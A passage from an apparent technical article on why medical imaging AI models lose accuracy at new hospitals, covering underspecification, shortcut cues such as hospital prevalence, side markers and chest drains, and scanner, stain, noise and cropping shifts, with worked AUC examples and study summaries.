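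Averages may also make the positive trend look more reliable than it is. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for groups of images on which the trend fails. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, gives a chest X-ray example. Some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, though their average performance there was high.

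A model can have higher average accuracy than another and still be worse for most patients if it does much better on the rest. Suppose model A is right for 84% of a group that makes up three quarters of patients and for 100% of the rest, while model B is right for 86% and 90%. Model A has the higher average, 88% against 87%, but is worse for most patients. The method looks for images where the trend fails, so it isn't surprising that it finds some. The groups matter more if the images in them share something a hospital could recognise, and Salaudeen and colleagues report that they do.

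Other recent work gives a mixed picture of how much the random seed matters:

- *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between seeds to a method for judging whether one medical imaging model really beats another. In its simulations, this raises the amount of evidence needed to claim an improvement.
- *MVC-Bench* (2026) trained medical models that link images with text three times each. How much their calibration changed with the seed depended strongly on the underlying network.
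- *Nanopath* (2026) found very little variation in models for tissue images. Three runs of its main training recipe scored between 0.616 and 0.620 on a combined measure of performance. That measure wasn't designed to test a shift, and D'Amour's retinal networks also looked alike until the fifth camera.
- *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examined how well 56 models trained on ordinary photographs could be used to detect unfamiliar images. Detection improved with test accuracy up to the level of a standard network, then declined slightly.

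### Models that learn rules can differ too

Underspecification can occur even if Elton's second premise is false and networks learn general rules instead of fitting locally. In the vertebra task, one network might learn to find the last ribs and another to recognise the shape of L1. Both rules would be general and would give the right answer for every patient with the usual ribs and vertebrae. The networks would give different answers for a patient with no twelfth ribs, but a test set without such patients wouldn't show the difference.

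Even a model with exactly the right formula can be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues show this with a standard model of an epidemic, in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate β per day and stay infectious for an average of *D* days. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of

$$\beta-\frac{1}{D}$$

so early data reveal only this difference. It is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and *D* is 10, and also if β is 1.2 and *D* is 1. The two versions fit the early data equally well. But the model's equations imply that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the longer infectious period, compared with about 1.5% with the shorter one.

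The team found the same problem in real data. They built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. People tend to inherit certain genetic variants together in groups, so each model could use a different variant from each group with little effect on its accuracy. The models were about equally accurate on British participants, but their accuracy varied far more on other participants. A model's accuracy on the first group was only weakly related to its accuracy on the second (rank correlation 0.135). Each model applies one formula to everyone, so local fitting can't explain the variation.

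Local fitting also does not always produce such variation. A nearest-neighbour program with a fixed measure of similarity gives the same answers every time someone builds it from the same examples. Differences between retrained networks, like those in the Alzheimer's study, are therefore not evidence that the networks fit locally.

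## Cues that hold only at the training hospitals

Some failures at new hospitals are common to every network trained on the same data. One explanation is that the networks learned a simple rule that fits all their training data but doesn't hold at other hospitals.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to the disease, such as a metal tag that appears only on sick patients' X-rays. Scanner artefacts, imaging protocols, hospital routines and imbalances between groups of patients can create such cues, according to *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026).

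A network that follows a rule about the tag is not necessarily fitting locally, and it can fail even on an X-ray that looks ordinary. Shortcut learning is therefore an alternative to Elton's second premise, but it leads to the same conclusion about test scores.

### A good score from the hospital alone

Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 test X-rays, and the prevalence of pneumonia is 30% at hospital A and 1% at hospital B. A model uses no information from the lungs. It detects which hospital each X-ray came from and outputs that hospital's prevalence as the patient's risk.

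The AUC is calculated by pairing every sick patient with every healthy one. A pair gets one point if the sick patient has the higher score and half a point if the scores are equal.

| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 300 × 990 = 297,000 | 297,000 |
| A | A | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | 105,000 |
| B | B | 10 × 990 = 9,900 | 4,950 |
| B | A | 10 × 700 = 7,000 | 0 |

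The total is 406,950 points from 523,900 pairs, an AUC of about 0.78. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5. The model is also perfectly calibrated on these patients, so a calibration check wouldn't reveal the problem either.

Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, give a formula for any number of data sources. For two hospitals of equal size, with prevalence $p_A$ higher than $p_B$, it reduces to

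$$\text{AUC}=\frac12\left(\frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B}+\frac{1-p_B}{2-p_A-p_B}\right)$$

The first fraction is the share of sick patients who come from A, and the second is the share of healthy patients who come from B. The result measures how well a model could do by recognising only the source, so it isn't an upper limit on a model's score.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found this problem in real data in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia prevalence was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained the same type of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, then measured the AUC on patients held out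 of training.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the jointly trained network did about as well as the network trained there alone. Its pooled score of 0.931 was much higher than any other in the table, but recognising the hospital could account for much of this apparent improvement. A trivial model that ranked patients only by their hospital's prevalence scored 0.861 on the pooled images.

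The network's score probably fell to 0.815 in Indiana because it lost the advantage of comparing patients at two very different hospitals, not because it got worse at finding pneumonia. It had scored only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested within each training hospital separately.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall prevalence was 5% in every set, but the prevalence at each hospital varied. The last column applies the formula above, assuming that the test images had the same prevalences.

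| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on both pooled | AUC in Indiana | AUC from the hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the networks did on pooled images, but they did no better on images from Indiana. Accuracy in Indiana may even have fallen, but this is less certain because only 39 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the five networks overlap.

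Another network identified the source hospital of more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Metal markers showing the patient's left or right side helped, but they weren't necessary. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

Zech and colleagues also found a possible shortcut inside Mount Sinai. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia prevalence was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

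Shortcuts based on differences between hospitals can't explain every drop in performance in the first table. The networks trained only at NIH or only at Mount Sinai also did worse at the other hospital, although their training images contained no such differences. They may have used cues that vary within a single hospital, but the two hospitals' labels also differed. Mount Sinai's labelling software applied the pneumonia label more liberally, including to cases in which the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

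### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

The two-hospital problem is worst when one source supplies all the sick patients and another all the healthy ones. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee noted that several teams had trained COVID-19 detectors this way. They recreated the approach with 408 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection drawn from scientific articles and websites, and 112,120 NIH X-rays as negatives. They also built a second dataset whose positive and negative images came from different collections but the same region, Valencia in Spain.

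DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.995 on its held-out images and 0.70 on the Spanish dataset. Those trained on the Spanish dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on its held-out images and 0.76 on the first dataset. Taking both groups of patients from one region evidently did not remove the problem.

Simpler models had a similar gap, so the size of the network didn't explain it. The gap also remained when the team counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The team checked this because a positive label might have meant something different in the two sources. X-rays in scientific articles tend to show clear signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests.

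They then moved suspected cues between images. In one negative X-ray, they replaced the side marker with one from a positive X-ray, which raised the network's probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. When they instead swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four had a larger effect. The reverse swap lowered the probability for a positive patient from 99.995% to about 99%, which would still have counted as positive.

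In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1%. That is a large relative change but probably not enough to alter a diagnosis. These examples come from individual images, so they show that the cues can matter but not how many patients they affect.

The networks hadn't completely ignored the disease. The team trained a second type of network to redraw X-rays, making negative ones look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed markers and image borders, but it also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such COVID-19 models was probably rare or non-existent, so there is little reason to think these failures harmed many patients.

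### Estimating the loss without outside images

A hospital often has no outside images for testing whether a model relies on shortcuts. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that needs only the original data. The test randomly rearranges the pixels within each image, which destroys the shapes of organs and disease and leaves only the mix of light and dark pixels. If a network trained on these scrambled images still predicts the diagnosis, it must be using that mix, which may depend on the scanner and its settings.

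They estimated the AUC at another hospital as

$$P_{\text{est}}=P_{\text{source}}-P_{\text{scrambled}}+0.5$$

where $P_{\text{source}}$ is the ordinary test AUC and $P_{\text{scrambled}}$ is the AUC of a network trained and tested on scrambled images. In one example, a network detected interstitial lung disease on CT with an AUC of 0.95, and its scrambled counterpart scored 0.85. The estimate was 0.95 − 0.85 + 0.5 = 0.60, and the actual AUC on CT scans from a different department was 0.66.

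The team applied the method to 13 datasets covering X-rays, CT, heart tracings (ECGs), lung sounds and written hospital notes. The table gives some of the comparisons. The estimates come from unrounded scores, so some differ by 0.01 from what the formula gives with rounded scores.

| Data and outside test | Ordinary AUC | Scrambled AUC | Estimated outside AUC | Actual outside AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
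| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Interstitial lung disease on CT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On average, the ordinary test score was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low. The estimate was sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so its errors partly cancel in that average. Their average size was about 0.05, still much smaller than 0.20. But the estimate was far too low for ECGs, and the ordinary score was slightly closer to the truth for networks trained on CheXpert alone.

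The method assumes that whatever a network learns from scrambled images will be useless elsewhere. This was nearly true in these tests, where networks trained on scrambled images had an average AUC of only 0.52 on scrambled images from outside. The assumption won't always hold, because disease can also change overall brightness, as when fluid in the lungs adds white pixels to an X-ray. The method can also miss shortcuts, because scrambling hides any that depend on shape or position without changing the mix of pixels.

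The subtraction has little theoretical basis. A network trained on scrambled images shows what brightness could contribute, but a network trained on normal images may rely on other cues. Polak and colleagues warn against subtracting their source-only AUC from a model's score. Ong Ly's formula is better treated as a rough warning than as a substitute for external validation.

### How to demonstrate a shortcut

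The most direct way to test whether a network relies on a cue is to change only that cue, as DeGrave's team did with the side markers. The random patches were an important control because any edit makes an image slightly unusual, and a network might react to that rather than to the changed cue. Even with a good control, this method can find only cues that somebody thought to test.

*RoentMod* (2025) introduces a tool that adds a sign of disease to a real chest X-ray, so researchers can check whether a model's other diagnoses change when they shouldn't. Training on pairs of real and edited images made models rely less on shortcuts and improved their accuracy on two outside datasets.

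*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) similarly edits X-rays to change the direction from which they appear to have been taken. A model can use this direction as a shortcut for detecting fluid around the lungs. With the strongest bias in the training data, reversing the apparent view gave a change rate of 0.593 in the model's predictions. Adding edited images to the training data reduced this to 0.115. However, editing software can alter other parts of the image by mistake. The method also assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both the view and the rest of the image, but according to the paper, real data probably violate this assumption.

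Researchers can also test a cue without editing images, by comparing real patients with and without it. The best-known example is the chest drain, a tube used to treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without. Patients with drains have already been treated, so the network did worse on the patients for whom a warning would be most useful. The comparison doesn't prove that the drains caused the difference, because patients with and without them may differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse.

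*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses a more controlled design. In its training data, 75% of patients with pneumothorax have a drain and 75% of those without it have none. The test set contains equal numbers of all four combinations. A model that relies only on drains would be 75% accurate on images like the training set and 50% accurate on the balanced set. One weakness is that another network supplied most of the drain labels for the CheXpert images. That network had an AUC of 0.84 on a test of just 60 images, though the researchers kept only its most confident labels.

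Testing within one hospital removes any advantage from recognising the hospital, as in the worked example, where the score is 0.5. The model could still be using shortcuts within the hospital, such as differences between the machines at Mount Sinai. A lower score within each hospital also doesn't prove that the model relied on recognising the hospital, since one hospital may have harder cases.

Polak and colleagues ran two further checks, which would also work on images, on five collections of speech recordings. First, they shuffled the depression labels within each collection and retrained their models, so that only differences between collections could still help. AUC was still higher in pooled testing than in testing on a collection left out of training, by an average of 0.060 across four ways of representing the speech. Second, they equalised the prevalence of depression across collections.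 For one of the representations, this cut the advantage with the real labels from 0.206 to 0.023, whereas removing a similar number of people without changing prevalence left it at 0.209.

If a network can predict the hospital from an image, the image contains a cue to the hospital, but a diagnostic model may not use it. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a network almost perfectly identified which of four public datasets an X-ray came from. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) also found recognisable differences between large, carefully prepared X-ray collections. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes between encoding such a cue and relying on it. Hospitals may also differ in how ill their patients are, and a good model should use that difference.

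Many studies use saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. DeGrave's team used them to choose which cues to test, but a map that highlights the lungs isn't evidence of a correct diagnosis. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested two networks at their training hospital and at outside hospitals in the United States and Vietnam. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to an error detector based on the network's confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011. For one of the networks, maps that concentrated more on the chest went with slightly more errors at the training hospital and fewer in Vietnam.

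External validation can miss shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from outside hospitals as well as in those from the training hospitals. If those features are correlated with COVID-19 in both sets of images, a model that relies on them will do well on both. A model that detects pneumothorax by looking for chest drains will also do well on both, because doctors everywhere use drains to treat the condition.

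### Does the error follow distance or the cue?

Local fitting predicts that errors grow as images become less like the training examples. Shortcut learning predicts errors wherever the cue gives the wrong answer. These predictions differ for some patients with pneumothorax if the training data include many patients with drains and some without.

| Patient with pneumothorax | Local fitting predicts | A drain shortcut predicts |
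|---|---|---|
| Drain, familiar scanner | Correct | Correct |
| No drain, familiar scanner | Usually correct | Missed |
| Drain, very different scanner | Unreliable | Correct, if the drain is still recognisable |
| No drain, very different scanner | Unreliable | Missed |

Evidence from the COVID-19 and pneumothorax networks suggests that they relied on shortcuts. The pneumothorax network did much worse on patients without drains, even though such patients are common and their X-rays look ordinary. Changing the side marker, which covers a small part of the image, affected the COVID-19 network far more than most random changes of the same size. In Zech's experiment, the networks had an advantage on pooled images only when prevalence differed between the hospitals.

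These results count against a simple version of local fitting in which distance means the difference between pixels. They don't rule out local fitting in the features a network computes, and a network that fits locally in this way can still use a shortcut. If those features respond strongly to the side marker, an X-ray with a new marker moves close to the positive training examples, and a program that copies the label of the nearest training example will make the same mistake.

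Local fitting is also a plausible explanation for errors where no cue has reversed, as when Bonnasse-Gahot's networks misclassified unusual digits. A network trained on adults could misclassify a child's X-ray even without a misleading tag or marker. A new hospital may cause both problems if its scanner was not represented in the training data and its markers no longer correlate with the disease.

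If local fitting is the problem, adding training examples should help wherever they resemble the new patients. More data won't help with a shortcut, though, when the added examples contain the same misleading link, and it may make the model worse.

In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a model on breast X-rays from a Canadian screening programme, where only 1.29% of examinations were suspicious. The model had an AUC of 0.737 on new images from the programme. When they added abnormal cases from two outside collections to the training data, but no outside normal cases, the AUC fell to between 0.620 and 0.644. A model could also identify which collection an image came from almost perfectly, although the team had prepared all the images in the same way.

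The model may have learned to treat the look of an outside image as a sign of cancer, which would explain the harm. With local fitting, the added images would more likely have brought little benefit, because they were unlike the Canadian ones. But the outside cancers may also have looked different from those found in screening, so the experiment doesn't establish why the harm occurred. Adding normal images from the same outside sources would help separate these explanations, but neither collection contains normal screening examinations.

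## Changes in scanner, noise and cropping

The equipment, the patients and the types of cancer may all have differed between collections in the mammography study. Elton's fourth premise, that images in clinical use often lie away from the training examples, is easier to test when only the image changes. If a laboratory scans one slide on two machines, the disease is the same in both images, so any difference between a model's two answers comes from the equipment.

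### How one patient can produce different pixels

A CT scanner measures how much X-ray passes through the body from many directions, and a computer reconstructs slices from those measurements. Noise is roughly proportional to 1/√dose, so a quarter of the dose doubles the noise. During reconstruction, the computer applies a filter called a kernel. A soft kernel blurs away noise along with fine detail, and a sharp kernel keeps both. *A BEMD-Based Quaternion Filtering Approach Sharp-to-Soft Kernel CT Image Conversion* (2026) lists eight commonly used body kernels on a single Siemens scanner.

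MRI has more settings. In a basic spin-echo scan, the brightness of a tissue is roughly

$$S\propto\rho\,\big(1-e^{-TR/T_1}\big)\,e^{-TE/T_2}$$

where ρ is the tissue's hydrogen density, and T₁ and T₂ are the times over which its magnetic signal recovers and fades. The operator chooses the repetition time *TR* and the echo time *TE*. Suppose two tissues differ only in T₁, which is 600 milliseconds in one and 1,000 in the other. With a *TR* of 500 milliseconds, the first is 44% brighter than the second, but with a *TR* of 2,000 it is only 12% brighter. T₁ also gets longer in a stronger magnet, so the same settings give different contrast at 1.5 and 3 tesla.

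In pathology images, the colours depend on the dyes and on how thickly a technician cuts the tissue. Scanners add further differences. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* that optics affect sharpness, light sources affect contrast, and each maker's software processes and compresses the image differently.

Positioning and cropping change where the organs appear in an image. The organs can also look larger or smaller, because software often resizes every image to the same number of pixels.

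Many of these changes hardly affect a human reader. Mild compression or a slightly tighter crop can be hard to notice. Colour differences between slide scanners are easy to see side by side, but pathologists can disregard them, according to *SCORPION* (Ryu, Song and colleagues, 2025). Heavy noise and missing anatomy hide the disease from people too, so a model that does worse on such images has not necessarily failed to extrapolate.

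### One scan reconstructed twice

Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, compared soft and sharp reconstructions of the same raw CT data. In both versions, a detection network measured the same 155 lung nodules, which are small spots that are sometimes early cancers. The measured diameter changed by an average of 0.27 mm.

That is a small change, but the guidelines for following up nodules have cut-offs at 6 and 8 mm, and eight of the 155 nodules (5.2%) moved into a different size category. In a larger group of 367 nodules, Soliman counted only changes of more than 0.41 mm, the variation expected between repeated scans. Of the nodules measuring 6–10 mm, 12% changed category (95% confidence interval 6–19%), while none of those above 10 mm did.

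The network's confidence that each nodule was there didn't change detectably. But the comparison includes only nodules the network found in both versions, so it can't show how many the network found in only one.

Soliman also simulated changes, one at a time, in about 180 other cases. Added noise lowered the network's confidence, mainly for nodules under 6 mm, but didn't affect their measured size. Changing the simulated kernel altered measured sizes but not confidence. The network still rarely missed a nodule outright. These results come from one network, and they suggest that knowing a change affects "image quality" isn't enough to predict which error it will cause.

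Compared with the real kernel, the simulated one changed diameters several times more, by about 1 mm, but changed the fine texture of the image only about an eighth as much. A test with artificial changes can therefore exaggerate one kind of error and understate another.

### One slide on several scanners

In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned breast-cancer slides from 384 patients on five scanners. They turned the images into features with 14 existing networks, 13 of them pathology foundation models (large networks pretrained on many tissue images). They trained small classifiers on a separate public collection to predict tumour grade and three routine markers that guide treatment.

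The AUC stayed largely the same across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted. A simple case shows how both can happen. Suppose a new scanner adds the same vector *v* to the features *h* of every slide, and the classifier's final step is linear:

$$w^\top(h+v)+b=(w^\top h+b)+w^\top v$$

Every patient's logit moves by the same amount, $w^\top v$. The ranking of patients doesn't change, so the AUC on that scanner stays the same. But if the shift is 1, a patient whose predicted risk was 40% now has a predicted risk of 64%, and a hospital that acts on any risk above 50% will treat that patient differently.

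*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) plotted the features of matching tissue from several scanners and found clouds of points with similar shapes, which suggests that changing scanners shifts the features by a nearly constant offset. But it also reports that correcting for the scanner required changes deep inside the network. Correcting a constant offset wouldn't require such changes, so the offset is probably only part of the explanation.

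Carloni and colleagues scanned 323 lung-cancer specimens on six scanners and used five foundation models to predict a mutation in the EGFR gene. For each of the 224 test specimens, they divided the standard deviation of the logits by the absolute value of their mean. This ratio averaged 0.32–0.45 across scanners, depending on the model, and 0.12–0.17 between two magnifications on one scanner. Comparing two scans instead of six lowers the ratio somewhat, but not enough to explain the difference.

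This measure is hard to relate to clinical harm because it becomes very large when the average logit is near zero. Logits of 0.05 and 0.15 give a value of 0.5, although the corresponding probabilities are 51% and 54%. The figures show that the scanner affects the output, but not how many patients would get a different result.

Ryu and colleagues measured agreement between scanners more directly. They scanned 48 slides on each of five scanners and cut out ten regions per slide, the same ones in every scan, giving 480 regions. A network trained on slides from only two of the scanners then marked cancer, the supporting tissue around it, and background. They scored the agreement between its markings on two scans with the Dice measure, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two marked areas. Agreement averaged 84.9% across all pairs of scanners and 75.6% for the worst pair.

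Randomly changing the colours of the training images raised agreement for the worst pair to 78.7%, and a method that also varied other aspects of their appearance raised it to 82.0%. So colour explains only some of the disagreement. A network can also make the same mistake on every scanner, so high agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy.

Staining may matter more than the scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used PLISM, a public set of tissue samples prepared with 13 stains and scanned on seven scanners. Seven foundation models had to find the image of the same spot among 256 candidates, where guessing would succeed 0.4% of the time. They succeeded in 75–98% of cases when only the scanner changed and in 56–83% when the stain changed. However, the same slice can't be stained 13 ways, so the different stains were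 applied to neighbouring slices with slightly different cells. Some of the extra difficulty therefore comes from differences in the tissue.

### Noise and cropping in steps

Researchers can also increase one change gradually to see where a model starts to fail. Adding noise to a finished CT image isn't very realistic, because reconstruction gives noise its own texture. *RIQE* (2026) describes a better method, in which the providers of a public collection added noise to the raw measurements and then reconstructed the images again, simulating 10% of the usual dose for chest scans and 25% for abdominal scans. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) provides real scans of an artificial body at five doses from 1 to 14 milligray, which corresponds to a nearly fourfold range of noise.

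Even a perfect reader would lose some accuracy as noise increases. Suppose an image provides a score for disease that follows bell curves of equal width in sick and healthy patients, with averages three standard deviations apart at full dose. If image noise is the only source of variation, the best possible AUC at a fraction *q* of the full dose is

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{3\sqrt q}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

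where Φ is the cumulative bell curve.

| Dose | Noise compared with full dose | Best possible AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 times | 0.98 |
| 50% | 1.4 times | 0.93 |
| 25% | 2.0 times | 0.86 |
| 10% | 3.2 times | 0.75 |

These values are calculated, not measured on a medical network, and serve as a baseline for noise tests. If a network's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.75 at a tenth of the dose, the missing information would explain the whole fall, whereas a fall to 0.60 would mean the network was also handling the noise badly.

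Cropping can have almost no effect up to a point and then a large one. Doctors often suspect an enlarged heart if it takes up more than half the width of the chest. For example, a chest X-ray might show a heart 14 cm wide in a chest 30 cm wide. Software crops the X-ray evenly from both sides and resizes it to 224 pixels across.

| Width kept | Heart, in pixels | Visible chest, in pixels | Heart divided by visible chest |
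|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 78 | 168 | 0.47 |
| 35 cm | 90 | 192 | 0.47 |
| 30 cm | 105 | 224 | 0.47 |
| 25 cm | 125 | 224 | 0.56 |

A network could judge whether a heart is enlarged by its size in pixels or by its size relative to the chest, and both rules could score well on uncropped X-rays of adults of similar size. As the images were cropped more tightly, the first rule would make growing errors from the first crop. The second would stay right until the crop cut off the edges of the chest, and then it could call a normal heart enlarged.

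Trained networks can be sensitive to position as well, as DeGrave's team found when they moved the shoulders in a chest X-ray.

Developers can sometimes correct differences in scale before the model receives the image. One of the scanners Thiringer and colleagues used had half the magnification of the others, so they rescaled every slide to make a pixel cover the same width of tissue. This showed cells at the same scale in every image, but it couldn't restore detail that the lower-magnification scanner hadn't captured.

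### When the hospital changes with the scanner

Larger effects often come from studies in which more than the scanner changed. Thaeter, Niedermair and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology*, trained a network to tell whether a laboratory had preserved tissue in formalin and paraffin or by freezing. The network used small preview images so that a laboratory could catch wrong labels before making a full scan. All 1,200 training slides came from the Technical University of Munich.

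| Source of test slides | Scanner | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical University of Munich | Leica GT450DX, as in training | 89% | 0.94 |
| The Cancer Genome Atlas | Leica AT2 | 81% | 0.88 |
| Augsburg | Philips UFS | 56% | 0.72 |
| Regensburg | 3DHISTECH P1000 | 50% | 0.72 |

On the Augsburg slides, the network did no better than if it had called every slide formalin-fixed, which would have been correct for 392 of the 695. The Regensburg set had equal numbers of both kinds, and the reported F1 score, which combines the rates of missed cases and false alarms, implies that the network gave well over 90% of those slides the same label.

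But an AUC of 0.72 means the network still ranked the slides better than chance. If the scores of the two kinds of slide follow bell curves of equal width, a better threshold would raise the accuracy in Regensburg to about 66%. So part of the failure looks like the shifted logits described above, but the network also became worse at telling the two kinds apart.

Thaeter and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the scanners, suggesting differences in colour calibration, optics and the way each machine makes its preview image. The result fits that explanation, but the hospital changed along with the scanner, and each laboratory prepares tissue in its own way, so tissue preparation could also explain the drop. Accuracy fell by only 8 percentage points on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, which come from more than 140 institutions. This is some evidence for the scanner explanation,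 because it shows that changing hospitals is not enough by itself to cause a collapse, though something particular to Augsburg and Regensburg might be.

Guo, Lu and colleagues looked for the same effect in radiology in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024). They divided seven public collections by scanner maker, trained networks on one maker's images, and tested them on images from both. AUC was lower on the other maker's images, by an average of 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-rays and 0.02 for CT. They suggest that the drop is smallest for CT because its settings are more standardised.

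That ranking depends heavily on one collection of prostate scans. Without it, the average loss for MRI is about 0.03, close to the average for CT. Guo and colleagues also compared each network's scores on two different groups of patients, so an apparent scanner effect could arise because one group was harder. The table rearranges some of their results to compare two networks on the same test images.

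| Task | Test images from | AUC, trained on the same maker | AUC, trained on the other maker or makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate tumour, MRI | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.657 |
| Prostate tumour, MRI | other makers | 0.692 | 0.505 |
| Breast cancer stage, MRI | GE | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Breast cancer stage, MRI | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.764 |
| Heart enlargement, X-ray | maker 3 | 0.898 | 0.801 |
| Heart enlargement, X-ray | maker 5 | 0.917 | 0.880 |
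| Lung nodule malignancy, CT | GE | 0.932 | 0.895 |
| Lung nodule malignancy, CT | other makers | 0.943 | 0.900 |
| Virus in throat tumour, CT | GE | 0.749 | 0.738 |
| Virus in throat tumour, CT | Toshiba | 0.725 | 0.751 |

The network trained on the same maker's images did better in nine of these ten comparisons. In Guo's original comparison, the breast network trained on Siemens scans scored slightly higher on GE scans than on Siemens scans, but only because the GE patients were easier to classify. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between repeated training runs. The patients, and sometimes the hospitals, also differed between makers, so the same-maker networks may have been helped by similarities in the patients as well as the equipment.

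#### Field strength in brain MRI

*Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers, 2025) compared eight methods that learn what healthy brains look like and flag anything unusual. It tested the methods on scans of healthy people, so anything flagged counted as a false alarm. One group had 139 scans from 1.5-tesla machines, another had 105 from 3-tesla machines, and a third group came from a 3-tesla dataset whose images resembled the training data. The table shows the share of the image that five of the methods flagged.

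| Method | 1.5 tesla | 3 tesla | Images like those in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IterMask | 16.0% | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| Reverse Distillation | 8.0% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| PatchCore | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| ANDi | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Disyre | 0.08% | 0.20% | 0.04% |

Six of the eight methods produced more false alarms on 1.5-tesla scans than on 3-tesla scans. ANDi and Disyre produced more at 3 tesla, though ANDi only after a final smoothing step. For several methods, the gap between 1.5 and 3 tesla was smaller than the gap between the 3-tesla group and the familiar images, so field strength is probably not the main cause. The people and scanning protocols also differed, since the 1.5-tesla scans came from Munich, Oulu and Orangeburg, and the 3-tesla scans from Atlanta, Palo Alto and Ann Arbor.

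In a second test, Frotscher and colleagues controlled for the severity of disease by grouping stroke patients by the amount of brain damage. They then compared patients scanned on machines represented in the training data with patients scanned on other machines. Among patients with the most damage, ANDi and Disyre outlined the damage significantly less well on the unfamiliar machines. Most methods that compare features from a pretrained network weren't significantly affected. For all the methods, the amount of damage affected performance more than the scanner did.

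#### Camelyon17

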